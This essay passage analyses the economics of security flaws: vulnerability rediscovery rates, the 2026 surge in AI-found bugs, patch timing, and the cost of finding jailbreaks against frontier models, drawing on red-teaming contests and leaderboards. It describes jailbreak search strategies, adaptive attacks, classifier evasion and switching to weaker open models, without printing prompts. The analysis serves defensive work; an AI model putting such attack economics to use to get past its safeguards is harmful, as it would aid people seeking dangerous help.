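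Two larger studies appeared in 2017 and seemed to disagree. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presented a study by RAND, an American research institute, of a private collection of zero-day exploits. RAND counted a collision when someone else independently found a flaw and made it public. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance of a collision was below 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% within a year, while 40% of the flaws became public over the lifetime of the collection. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and other open-source software, and estimated that two or more parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

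Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports in vendors' records. Many bounty hunters search the same products, and every flaw in those records is one that an outsider could find. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted exploits that would last, and its method would miss cases where a second party found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections, and that comparing several private ones would have been better. The choice of period also matters a great deal, according to slides from Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. A steady rate of 5.7% a year would imply an average life of about 17 years, but RAND estimated 6.9 years, so 5.7% should not be treated as a constant.

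The long lives in RAND's data suggest that rediscovery is rare, which supports Rescorla. But they also suggest that an attacker who does find a flaw may use it for years, far longer than the month Rescorla had in mind, which makes private exploitation more harmful. Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, disputed RAND's figure in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, saying the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three.

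### What one fix is worth

A made-up example shows how much expected losses from attacks depend on the rediscovery rate. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that will stay in use for one more year. If an attacker finds it too, private exploitation will cost users $2 million. The table gives the expected losses under Rescorla's rule, using RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% and the top of Herr and colleagues' range.

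| How the fix reaches users | Researcher reports the flaw | Silence, 5.7% rediscovery | Silence, 20% rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow patching; public attacks cost $10 million | $10 million | $684,000 | $2.4 million |
| Automatic updates; public attacks cost $250,000 | $250,000 | $128,250 | $450,000 |
| Central fix with no public attacks | $0 | $114,000 | $400,000 |

With slow patching, not reporting a flaw is better at either study's rate. With automatic updates, the break-even rate is about 11%, so the better choice depends on which study is right. With a central fix, reporting is always better, and the fix is worth making if it costs less than the losses it prevents. A developer that hosts its own model is close to the central-fix case because attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer, although they can still probe the model to see what changed.

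The example leaves out depletion, which would make each report slightly more valuable because later searches would be harder. It also assumes that an attacker who lacks this flaw does no damage. If flaws are plentiful, the attacker will use another, and much of the apparent saving disappears.

### The surge of 2026

AI has since made searching for flaws much easier, which provides something like a natural experiment on whether finding them depletes the supply. In November 2026, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total. Applying Rescorla's rule requires knowing how many of the other flaws an attacker would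 have found if nobody had reported them, which the exploited share does not show.

In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI vulnerability research and checked common predictions about it against a decade of public records. CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, and the monthly count almost quadrupled between January and October. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder. That share is a minimum because most records name no tool, so it remains uncertain how much of the surge is due to AI.

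Decades of searching seem to have left many severe bugs in old code. Monthly reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as common in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the general rise in reports, but old bugs also became a larger share of the total. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has swept existing code, while others argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never catch up. Lbath and colleagues see "no sign of exhaustion so far" in the code they could date, but they could date the code for most Linux kernel records and only 2% to 3% of the others. A few months of rising reports also cannot rule out a later decline.

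Firefox and OpenBSD provide the best evidence of depletion, but both still contained undiscovered flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 alone. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, had found 271 bugs for one Firefox release and also found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD. Mozilla's bug counts are not directly comparable with the 1,630 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues counted over nine years, but the difference in pace is large. Most likely, earlier searchers were running low on the flaws their methods could find, while many others remained. A falling rate of reports therefore gives little assurance that someone with a better method won't find more.

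AI may also raise the rediscovery rate without depleting the supply of flaws. Anyone can now run much the same models on the same code, which is a stronger version of Ozment's point about shared tools. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. One case and one project's policy are not enough to estimate a rate, but if rediscovery has become common, RAND's 5.7% is out of date, and fixing a flaw is worth more than it used to be even if the supply is endless. Checking and repairing flaws is then more likely to be the constraint than finding them.

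### What depletion would mean for a model

Jailbreaks have no natural unit to count, so depletion would have to be measured by effort. If fixes use up the supply, attackers of the same skill would need more attempts or more time to succeed after each round of fixes. A fix that also weakens related prompts could reduce the supply more than a software patch does.

Old flaws in OpenBSD became scarcer because most of its code stayed the same for seven and a half years. AI developers, by contrast, replace leading models within months, and retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour. Finding flaws in one model can therefore reduce the supply in the next only if the same jailbreak techniques work on both.

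The best public evidence comes from a contest in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in breaking AI systems, held it in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Entrants tried to make 22 AI agents break rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by giving out private data or carrying out forbidden financial actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about one in 30.

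The organisers then ran some of the most effective attacks against 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. An attack that worked on one model or task often worked on others, and larger, more capable models were not reliably harder to break. These models are now old, and later ones may resist the same attacks better, but the fact that attacks so often worked across models suggests that the weaknesses had common causes rather than coming from one company's training.

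Jailbreak techniques that work on many models have partly the same effect as unchanged code in OpenBSD. Such a technique can outlast any one model, so a defence against it may remain valuable after the developer retires the model it was built for. An attacker blocked by one developer can also use the same technique on a competitor's model.

The contest could not test whether finding flaws uses up the supply, because that would require developers to fix flaws as people find them and then measure how much harder the next ones are to find. Its 60,000 successes are a count of successful attempts, which could have come from a few dozen techniques with small variations or from several thousand distinct ones.

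### Whether finders converge

High transfer makes convergence likely because people attacking different models can find the same weaknesses. Willison's observation that EchoLeak was a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products also suggests convergence. But transfer shows only that models share weaknesses, while rediscovery requires different people to find a technique independently. Contest entrants can read published techniques, learn from one another and reuse whatever won last time, so a thousand submissions of the same idea may represent only one independent discovery.

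For a developer deciding whether to fix something, copying matters as much as independent discovery. A technique already circulating on a forum is one that attackers will have, whoever thought of it first. The harder question is what they do once it stops working. Suppose *L* is the loss if attackers use a technique, *p* the chance that they find or copy it, and *s* the share of the loss that would happen anyway because they switch to something else. A central fix then saves

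*p* × *L* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose 90% of a $2 million loss would happen anyway. Fixing a widely shared technique with *p* at 80% saves $160,000, while fixing an obscure one with *p* at 5.7% saves $11,400. If either fix would cause $50,000 worth of false refusals, the developer should block only the shared technique. Rescorla's worry about publicity mostly does not apply to hosted models, but the underlying question still matters because a large supply of substitutes keeps *s* high.

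Ecologists have a method for this kind of problem that would give at least a rough size for the supply. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two teams working separately find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> techniques, with *m* on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ (*n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub>) / *m*

Suppose one team finds 40 techniques and the other finds 50. If 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100, of which the teams have found 70. If only 2 appear on both, the estimated total is 1,000, of which they have found 88. The estimate will tend to be too low, because both teams are likely to find the easy techniques and miss the hard ones. The method also requires an agreed way to decide when two prompts use the same technique.

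The data for such a calculation are mostly missing. Herr and colleagues could look for duplicates because open-source projects publish their bug records. No leading AI developer appears to publish a comparable record for jailbreaks. There is good reason not to publish the prompts themselves, but a useful record could leave them out. For each report, it would give the date, the model version, a broad technique family, whether someone had reported the technique before, and whether the finder already knew of it. It would also need some measure of effort, including searches that found nothing, or it would have the same problem as OpenSSL's low counts before Heartbleed. Contest organisers are probably best placed to start, since they already hold the submissions and could ask some entrants to work without contact with the rest.

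## What an attack costs to find

If a developer cannot count jailbreaks down to zero, it can still ask how much an attacker must spend to find one. Suppose an attacker draws candidate attacks at random from a large pool. A share *q* of the pool works, and testing each candidate costs *c*. The attacker needs 1/*q* trials on average, so the expected cost is

*c* / *q*

A fix that removes a share *s* of the working attacks raises this to

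*c* / (*q* × (1 − *s*))

Removing half of the working attacks doubles the cost of finding one, removing 90% multiplies it by ten, and removing 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from removing the last few percent. The cost depends on the fraction of attempts that work, not on how many working attacks exist. If a million working attacks were hidden among a billion failures, finding one would still take about a thousand trials on average.

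### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding an attack on four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses 67 building blocks for attacks, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, or variants. The team tested 1,000 variants assembled at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer designed by hand.

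Each variant had to extract harmful help in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The full test had 72 requests per domain. Half asked for technical details that are dangerous whoever wants them, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages:

1. It tried each variant on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least half.
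2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
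| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

The counts include every variant that was universal in at least one domain. They are probably too low, because in a sample of 600 answers the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. At that miss rate, a variant that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the last stage.

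Biology was an exception for the two weaker models. The team's cost estimates list no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models. Google and SpaceXAI blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests before the model answered, but almost none of the requests about explosives. A separate screen may explain the difference, although GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted attacks in domains where OpenAI blocked few requests in advance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates the result when it says a $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain.

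### Working through the Grok figures

For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 trials succeeded, so *q* is 6.3%. At $58 per success, each trial cost about $3.65. A random searcher needs about 16 trials on average to succeed, but about one in three would still have no success after 16 trials, and one in twenty would have none after 46.

If SpaceXAI released a fix that removed 90% of the working attacks, the expected search would grow to about 159 trials and the cost to about $580. If the company instead blocked ten of the 63 jailbreaks individually, and nothing else changed, the cost would rise only to $69.

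An attacker's skill can cancel out a large fix. The red-teamer's variants succeeded 77% of the time against Grok, about twelve times the rate for random search. If a fix also blocked 90% of those successful variants, 7.7% of all the red-teamer's variants would still work, slightly above random search's success rate before the fix. The expert's time also costs money, but an attacker who has learned which building blocks work can reuse that knowledge.

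Random search still predicted well where the expert would succeed. Across the five domains and the two weaker models, the success rates of the two approaches had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently and did not uncover different ones. A developer could therefore use cheap automated tests to decide which domain to repair first, though these tests understate how easily a skilled attacker would succeed.

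### How FAR.AI priced a search

The $58 and $278 figures are the team's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it, so the team also modelled a budget-conscious attacker. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests in total and stops at the first one that reaches a 75% success rate.

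The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. It gives the attacker at most a 5% chance of accepting a technique whose true success rate is only 75%, and an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. The estimated cost is the product of four terms:

price per request × requests per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

In the simple model, the product of the first two terms is *c*, and the third term is 1/*q*. If one candidate in ten passes the first screen, the attacker averages 17.5 requests per candidate instead of 103.

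Correcting for near-duplicates raises the estimate when the successful variants share most of their building blocks. An attacker drawing at random from this exact pool would not need the correction, because only the share of working variants matters for that attacker. But another attacker's pool might lack the one idea behind all ten successes. Near-duplicates also matter to the defender, since one fix could block all ten.

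| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

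The method used to estimate cost can change which domain looks weakest. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by average spending, at $24 according to FAR.AI's announcement. In the model of a single attacker, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains where the team found a universal jailbreak. Near-duplicates among the cyber jailbreaks may account for some of the difference.

When no variant works, *q* could be zero and the cost infinite, so the team reports a lower bound. After 1,000 failures, *q* is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which the team converts to a minimum cost of $14,200. This figure is the same wherever no variant worked, including biology on Grok, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of each safeguard. A larger test with no successes would produce a higher bound.

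FAR.AI compared an average with a lower bound from a different calculation to reach its headline claim that the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold. Screening cuts the measured costs by a factor of about five to eleven but leaves the bound at $14,200, which suggests that the bound is closer to the cost of searching without a screen. The median cost of an unscreened search on Grok is $925, so a more cautious reading is that the gap is at least fifteenfold, though it could be far larger. The order of the models stayed the same at every setting the team tried.

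All the dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the work of building one. They also cover only static attacks, whose text does not change in response to the model's answers. FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

### Attackers who adapt

Attacks that adapt to a model's replies can succeed where static ones fail. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, static disguises produced harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. The strongest adaptive method succeeded on 5.0% of 7,826 harmful requests, which ranged from misinformation to malware. Each success was for a single request, so the result does not contradict FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak.

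An adaptive attempt costs more than a single prompt because it involves a whole search, but its success rate was well over a hundred times higher. Even if each attempt cost thirty times as much, each success would cost less than a quarter as much. Most successes came within one or two rounds of revision. An uncensored open-weight model ran the attacks without a human expert, which keeps labour costs low.

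Franco also found that the newer Fable 5.1 was easier to break than Fable 5. In the two families of attack tested on both models, 8.19% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.72% against Fable 5. The attacking model changed between the two rounds of testing, so a stronger attacker may explain some of the difference. Either way, a developer cannot assume that the cost of an attack rises with each release.

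Other rankings have also shifted since July. In August, F5, which sells security products, ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), as FAR.AI had. A later ranking in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put the newer Grok 4.7 High third.

Among more recent models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in November 2026 put the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The figures for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. Under the simple model, an attacker would need about 71 attempts to get one chemical weapons answer from Astra and about 18 from Neon. Finding a universal jailbreak would normally take longer.

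In Gray Swan's contest that month, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counted 4,508 red-teamers, who made 5.7 million attempts with an overall success rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever broke a model. An average *q* can therefore describe almost nobody, because the cost of finding an attack is low for a skilled minority and prohibitive for many others.

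### Expert hours

When people search for jailbreaks by hand, time is a better measure of their effort than computing charges. According to CNAS, by January 2026 red-teamers had spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. Automated search has since reduced the effort needed to find a jailbreak. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges within hours, and extended it to longer tasks with tools within days.

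If the chance of success per hour was constant, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak implies that finding one would take more than about 570 hours on average. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, 570 hours would cost about $85,000, and six hours would cost $900. These figures come from different models and teams, so they don't show that one safeguard became a hundred times weaker. But the difference suggests that a lower bound can be unreliable, because it covers only the methods the testers used.

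FAR.AI and the institute both tested GPT-5.5, so their results on it can be compared more directly. The institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours. About ten weeks later, around the start of July, FAR.AI ran its static variants against the model and found none. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness between the two tests. If it did not, a model that appears to cost more than $14,200 to break may take an expert with better methods less than a day.

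### What the attacker gains

Cost matters only in relation to what a successful attack is worth. For an attacker who wants money, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) gives a simple formula:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and developing the exploit

Criminals concentrate on widely used software because an exploit for a program with 10 million users costs more than one for a program with 10,000, but not a thousand times more. Suppose each victim yields $10 and the attack reaches every user. An exploit that costs $1 million makes a profit of $99 million on the larger program. Even if an exploit for the smaller program costs only $200,000, the attacker loses $100,000. Criminals favour ransomware for the same reason, since it works on almost any victim and they already have tools for it.

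A jailbreak has no fixed number of victims, but an attacker can reuse it until the developer blocks it. Let *v* be what one use of the model is worth to the attacker and *u* the number of uses before the fix. The answers may also be worse than the model would normally give. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as a share of the model's usual performance, counting only cases where the jailbreak worked. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbroken one gets 60%, the tax is 25%. With *t* for the tax, the attacker's net gain is

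(1 − *t*) × *v* × *u* − *c* / *q*

The original study could measure the tax exactly because it made models refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics. A large tax would help defenders because even a successful attack would leave the attacker with a model that gives poor answers.

The jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when it is jailbroken, is smaller for stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Many of the attacks disguise the request, and stronger models are better at working out what is being asked and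 answering it.

The strongest automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested evaded Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts, and it reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. For this attack, they found no trade-off between evading classifiers and preserving the quality of the answers, though defenders might hope for one.

The jailbreak tax is still substantial on some tasks. Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Timm and colleagues cite this research as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, but that overstates the findings. Multiple-choice biology questions are also weak evidence of whether a jailbroken model could guide somebody through months of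 laboratory work.

Under the formula, an attacker's profit depends on the tax, the search cost and the speed of a fix. Suppose each use is worth $100 before the tax and the attacker gets 50 uses before the developer reacts. After a 7.7% tax, those uses are worth $4,615. A search costing $58 is worthwhile, and it remains so if a fix removes 90% of the working attacks and raises the search cost to $580. The fix would have to remove almost 99% of them to make the search unprofitable. But if the developer blocks each new jailbreak after five uses, the attacker gains only about $460, so the 90% fix is enough to make the search unprofitable.

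### Switching to another model

An attacker who cannot afford to break one model may use another. FAR.AI therefore argues in its announcement that the security of the whole field depends on the weakest model within reach. Two of the group's other tests in 2026 suggest that very weak models are available. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% once they used a simple bypass. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

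Researchers also switch models to avoid refusals. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the harmful requests for their leaderboard. They then used open-weight models to rate the technical requests, because proprietary models frequently refused.

Suppose the attacker in the last example can also get help worth $80 per use from an open model, at no search cost. The jailbroken leading model provides $92.30 per use after the tax, so breaking it is worth only an extra $12.30 per use, or $615 over 50 uses. After a 90% fix, the cost of finding an attack would use up nearly all of that. A perfect fix would protect the developer's own model, but it would cut the attacker's net gain by only about 12%, from $4,557 to the $4,000 worth of help still available from the open model.

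The jailbreak tax also affects whether an attacker jailbreaks the leading model or uses an open one. At a tax of 33.1%, the leading model would provide only $66.90 of value per use, so the attacker would choose the open model even without a fix. The attacker would jailbreak the leading model if the tax were 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning beat an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions, so a somewhat weaker model is not always a full substitute. A fix is most valuable for tasks where the leading model is far better than any model attackers can use freely.

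### Attackers who do not want money

Microsoft's red team argues in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that security means making an attack cost more than it yields. This goal makes sense for fraud and ransomware, but it is much harder to apply to someone planning a mass killing, who expects no income from it and may be willing to spend everything they have. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone attackers, terrorist groups and states using AI models, and a typical criminal's profits are a poor guide to what any of them would spend.

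These attackers are limited by their money, time and skill. Vassilev's advice to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford is therefore more relevant to them than a comparison with profits. Raising the cost from $58 to $580 might stop a careless teenager, but a determined person could pay it, and the amount would be negligible to a state. An organised group could afford even $14,200. The need for expertise is probably a bigger obstacle for a lone attacker, although automated tools are reducing it.

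A longer search also gives the developer more chances to notice. FAR.AI's announcement describes a race between the attacker finding a vulnerable model and making enough noise for security staff to catch them. If a failed attempt leads to detection with probability *d*, the chance of finding a working attack before being caught is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *d*)

At the 6.3% success rate for Grok, an attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding before being caught, assuming that each failed attempt carries a 1% chance of being caught. A fix that removes 90% of the working attacks reduces this to 39%, and one that removes 99% reduces it to 6%. The risk of being caught can deter attackers whether or not they want money, but only if the developer does more than close an account that they can replace in minutes. The risk disappears when the attacker runs an open-weight model at home, because nobody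 else sees the failed attempts.

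## What a fix costs and how fast it reaches users

An exploit or a jailbreak is worth more to an attacker the longer it keeps working, so defenders need fixes that arrive quickly. The cost of a fix includes making, testing and delivering it, as well as its side effects. For ordinary software most of the cost is in delivery, while for hosted models most of it comes from side effects.

Suppose a vendor spends $100,000 making and testing a patch, and the owners of a million servers each spend $20 of labour installing it. The total is $20.1 million, nearly all of it for delivery, and then the spending stops. Now suppose an AI developer spends $1 million on a new classifier for a model that gets 100 million requests a day. Delivery is practically free. But if the classifier uses a tenth of a cent of extra computing per request and wrongly refuses one request in a thousand, at a cost of $2 to the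 user each time, it costs $300,000 a day for as long as it runs. It overtakes the patch after 64 days. (These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on what a refused request is worth to the person who sent it.)

### How long vendors take

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security firm Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories. In their sample, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was higher, at 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

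ZDI gives vendors 120 days to release a fix, and the yearly medians are all just under that limit. The medians exclude flaws that vendors never fixed. Vendors may be working to the deadline, in which case the medians are a poor guide to how long a repair takes. The React team released its fix four days after Davidson's report.

Google's Chrome browser is faster, with a median for outside reports of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that list an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they more often include a working test case or concern simpler bugs.

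So the surge of reports in 2026 has not noticeably slowed vendors down. But none of the sampled ZDI advisories credits an AI system, so the sample cannot show how vendors cope with flaws found by AI.

### How fast owners install a patch

Patch decay is the decline, after a fix comes out, in the share of systems that still lack it. Analysts usually measure it by its half-life, the time it takes for half of the vulnerable systems to get the fix. The security firm Qualys, in *Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0*, put the half-life of critical flaws at 29.5 days in 2008. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) followed programs such as browsers and document readers on 8.4 million computers over five years. Silent updates, which install themselves, reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* found that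 organisations generally need about a month. These sources measure different machines and flaws, but most of these half-lives are close to a month.

If owners patched at a constant rate, the share of machines still vulnerable *t* days after release would be

(1/2)<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

where *h* is the half-life in days.

| Days since release | Still vulnerable, 27-day half-life | Still vulnerable, 41-day half-life |
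|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 30 | 46% | 60% |
| 90 | 10% | 22% |
| 180 | 1% | 5% |

In practice, the later part of the curve is flatter. Research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that companies may need over six months to patch client software on 90% of machines, whereas the formula predicts three to four and a half months. Dumitraș (2015) gives two reasons. A computer may hold several copies of the same code, and its owner may patch only one. A patched machine can also become vulnerable again when someone installs an old version, or another program that contains the old code. Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

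Attackers often start much sooner than this. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, and 5 days after it in 2023. With a 27-day half-life, about 88% of machines are still unpatched on day 5. For 2025, Mandiant estimated that the first known attack came an average of 7 days before the patch.

Mandiant's average covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and first attacks are often narrow. Cyentia found that exploitation takes about two and a half months to reach half of its eventual spread across organisations. A company that patches within the first few weeks is too late to stop the earliest attackers but still avoids much of the later exploitation. AI could speed up exploitation, since Mythos Preview has turned public browser patches into working exploits within hours. Lbath and colleagues found no sign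 of a speed-up in CISA's list of exploited flaws, where the median delay from public record to listing has been 2 to 5 days every year since 2022.

### Why owners wait

Slow patching can be sensible, because a patch can break the system it protects. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, modelled the choice as a trade-off between two risks. The expected loss from installing a patch on day *t* is

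*B* × *b*(*t*) + *A* × *a*(*t*)

Here *B* is the cost of a faulty patch, and *b*(*t*) is the chance that a patch still has an undetected fault on day *t*. *A* is the cost of a break-in, and *a*(*t*) is the chance that one happens before the owner patches. Over time, *b*(*t*) falls as other users discover faults, and *a*(*t*) rises. From the data they collected, Beattie and colleagues estimated that the best times to patch are 10 and 30 days after release.

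Suppose a faulty patch costs a company $20,000 in downtime and a break-in costs $500,000. At release, the patch has a 5% chance of containing an undetected fault, and that chance halves every five days. Each day, attackers have a 0.01% chance of breaking into an unpatched machine. Waiting the first day saves about $129 in expected downtime and adds $50 in expected break-in losses. By day 7, waiting another day saves less than $50, so the company should install the patch then. If attackers become ten times as active, each day of waiting adds $500 in expected losses, and the company should patch at once.

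Faster attacks therefore justify earlier patching even if patches are no more reliable than they were in 2002. Many are now fairly reliable. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, only 3% of automated security updates to third-party components broke the program that used them, though projects accepted just 65% of the updates. Waiting also helps only if other companies install the patch first and find its faults.

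Releasing patches one by one makes customers install updates more often, but batching them leaves known flaws open. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models this as a game between a vendor and a firm. Their combined loss is lowest when the vendor's release schedule matches the firm's update schedule, but the schedules may not match if each side chooses its own. In the model, having the vendor share the cost of patching could align them, but making the vendor liable for damage could not do so on its own. This qualifies Anderson's advice to put the loss on whoever can prevent it, because here both parties must act to prevent a break-in.

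With a hosted model, one company both releases and installs the fix, so there are no schedules to coordinate. But customers can't delay the fix, so a business that depends on the model gets the new classifier on the first day, along with any fault in it.

### The queue of AI-found flaws

Both halves of the software process depend on somebody having time to write and review a patch. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, that time has become the tightest constraint. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives partners access to its Mythos models so they can look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds.

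VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's Glasswing ledger in early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes since September.

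Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives a higher patch count for the same date, 2 November, listing 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers, 3,635 acknowledged and 629 patched. VulnCheck probably counted only entries publicly marked "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts every patch it knows of. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism relies on a reading that Anthropic's numbers do not support. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products never enter the ledger. Most of the 37,966 findings are unreviewed candidates that no maintainer has received, so that total is the wrong denominator for judging how fast maintainers work.

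Even on Anthropic's figures, vulnerability reports are arriving faster than maintainers can patch them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the next 164 days, the net total of reports rose by about 21 a day and patches by about three. The number of unpatched reports nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if no more arrived.

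That projection is probably too gloomy. Many of the reports are recent, and patches normally come months after reports. Some also don't need a patch. Anthropic sends many reports without an outside check, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates.

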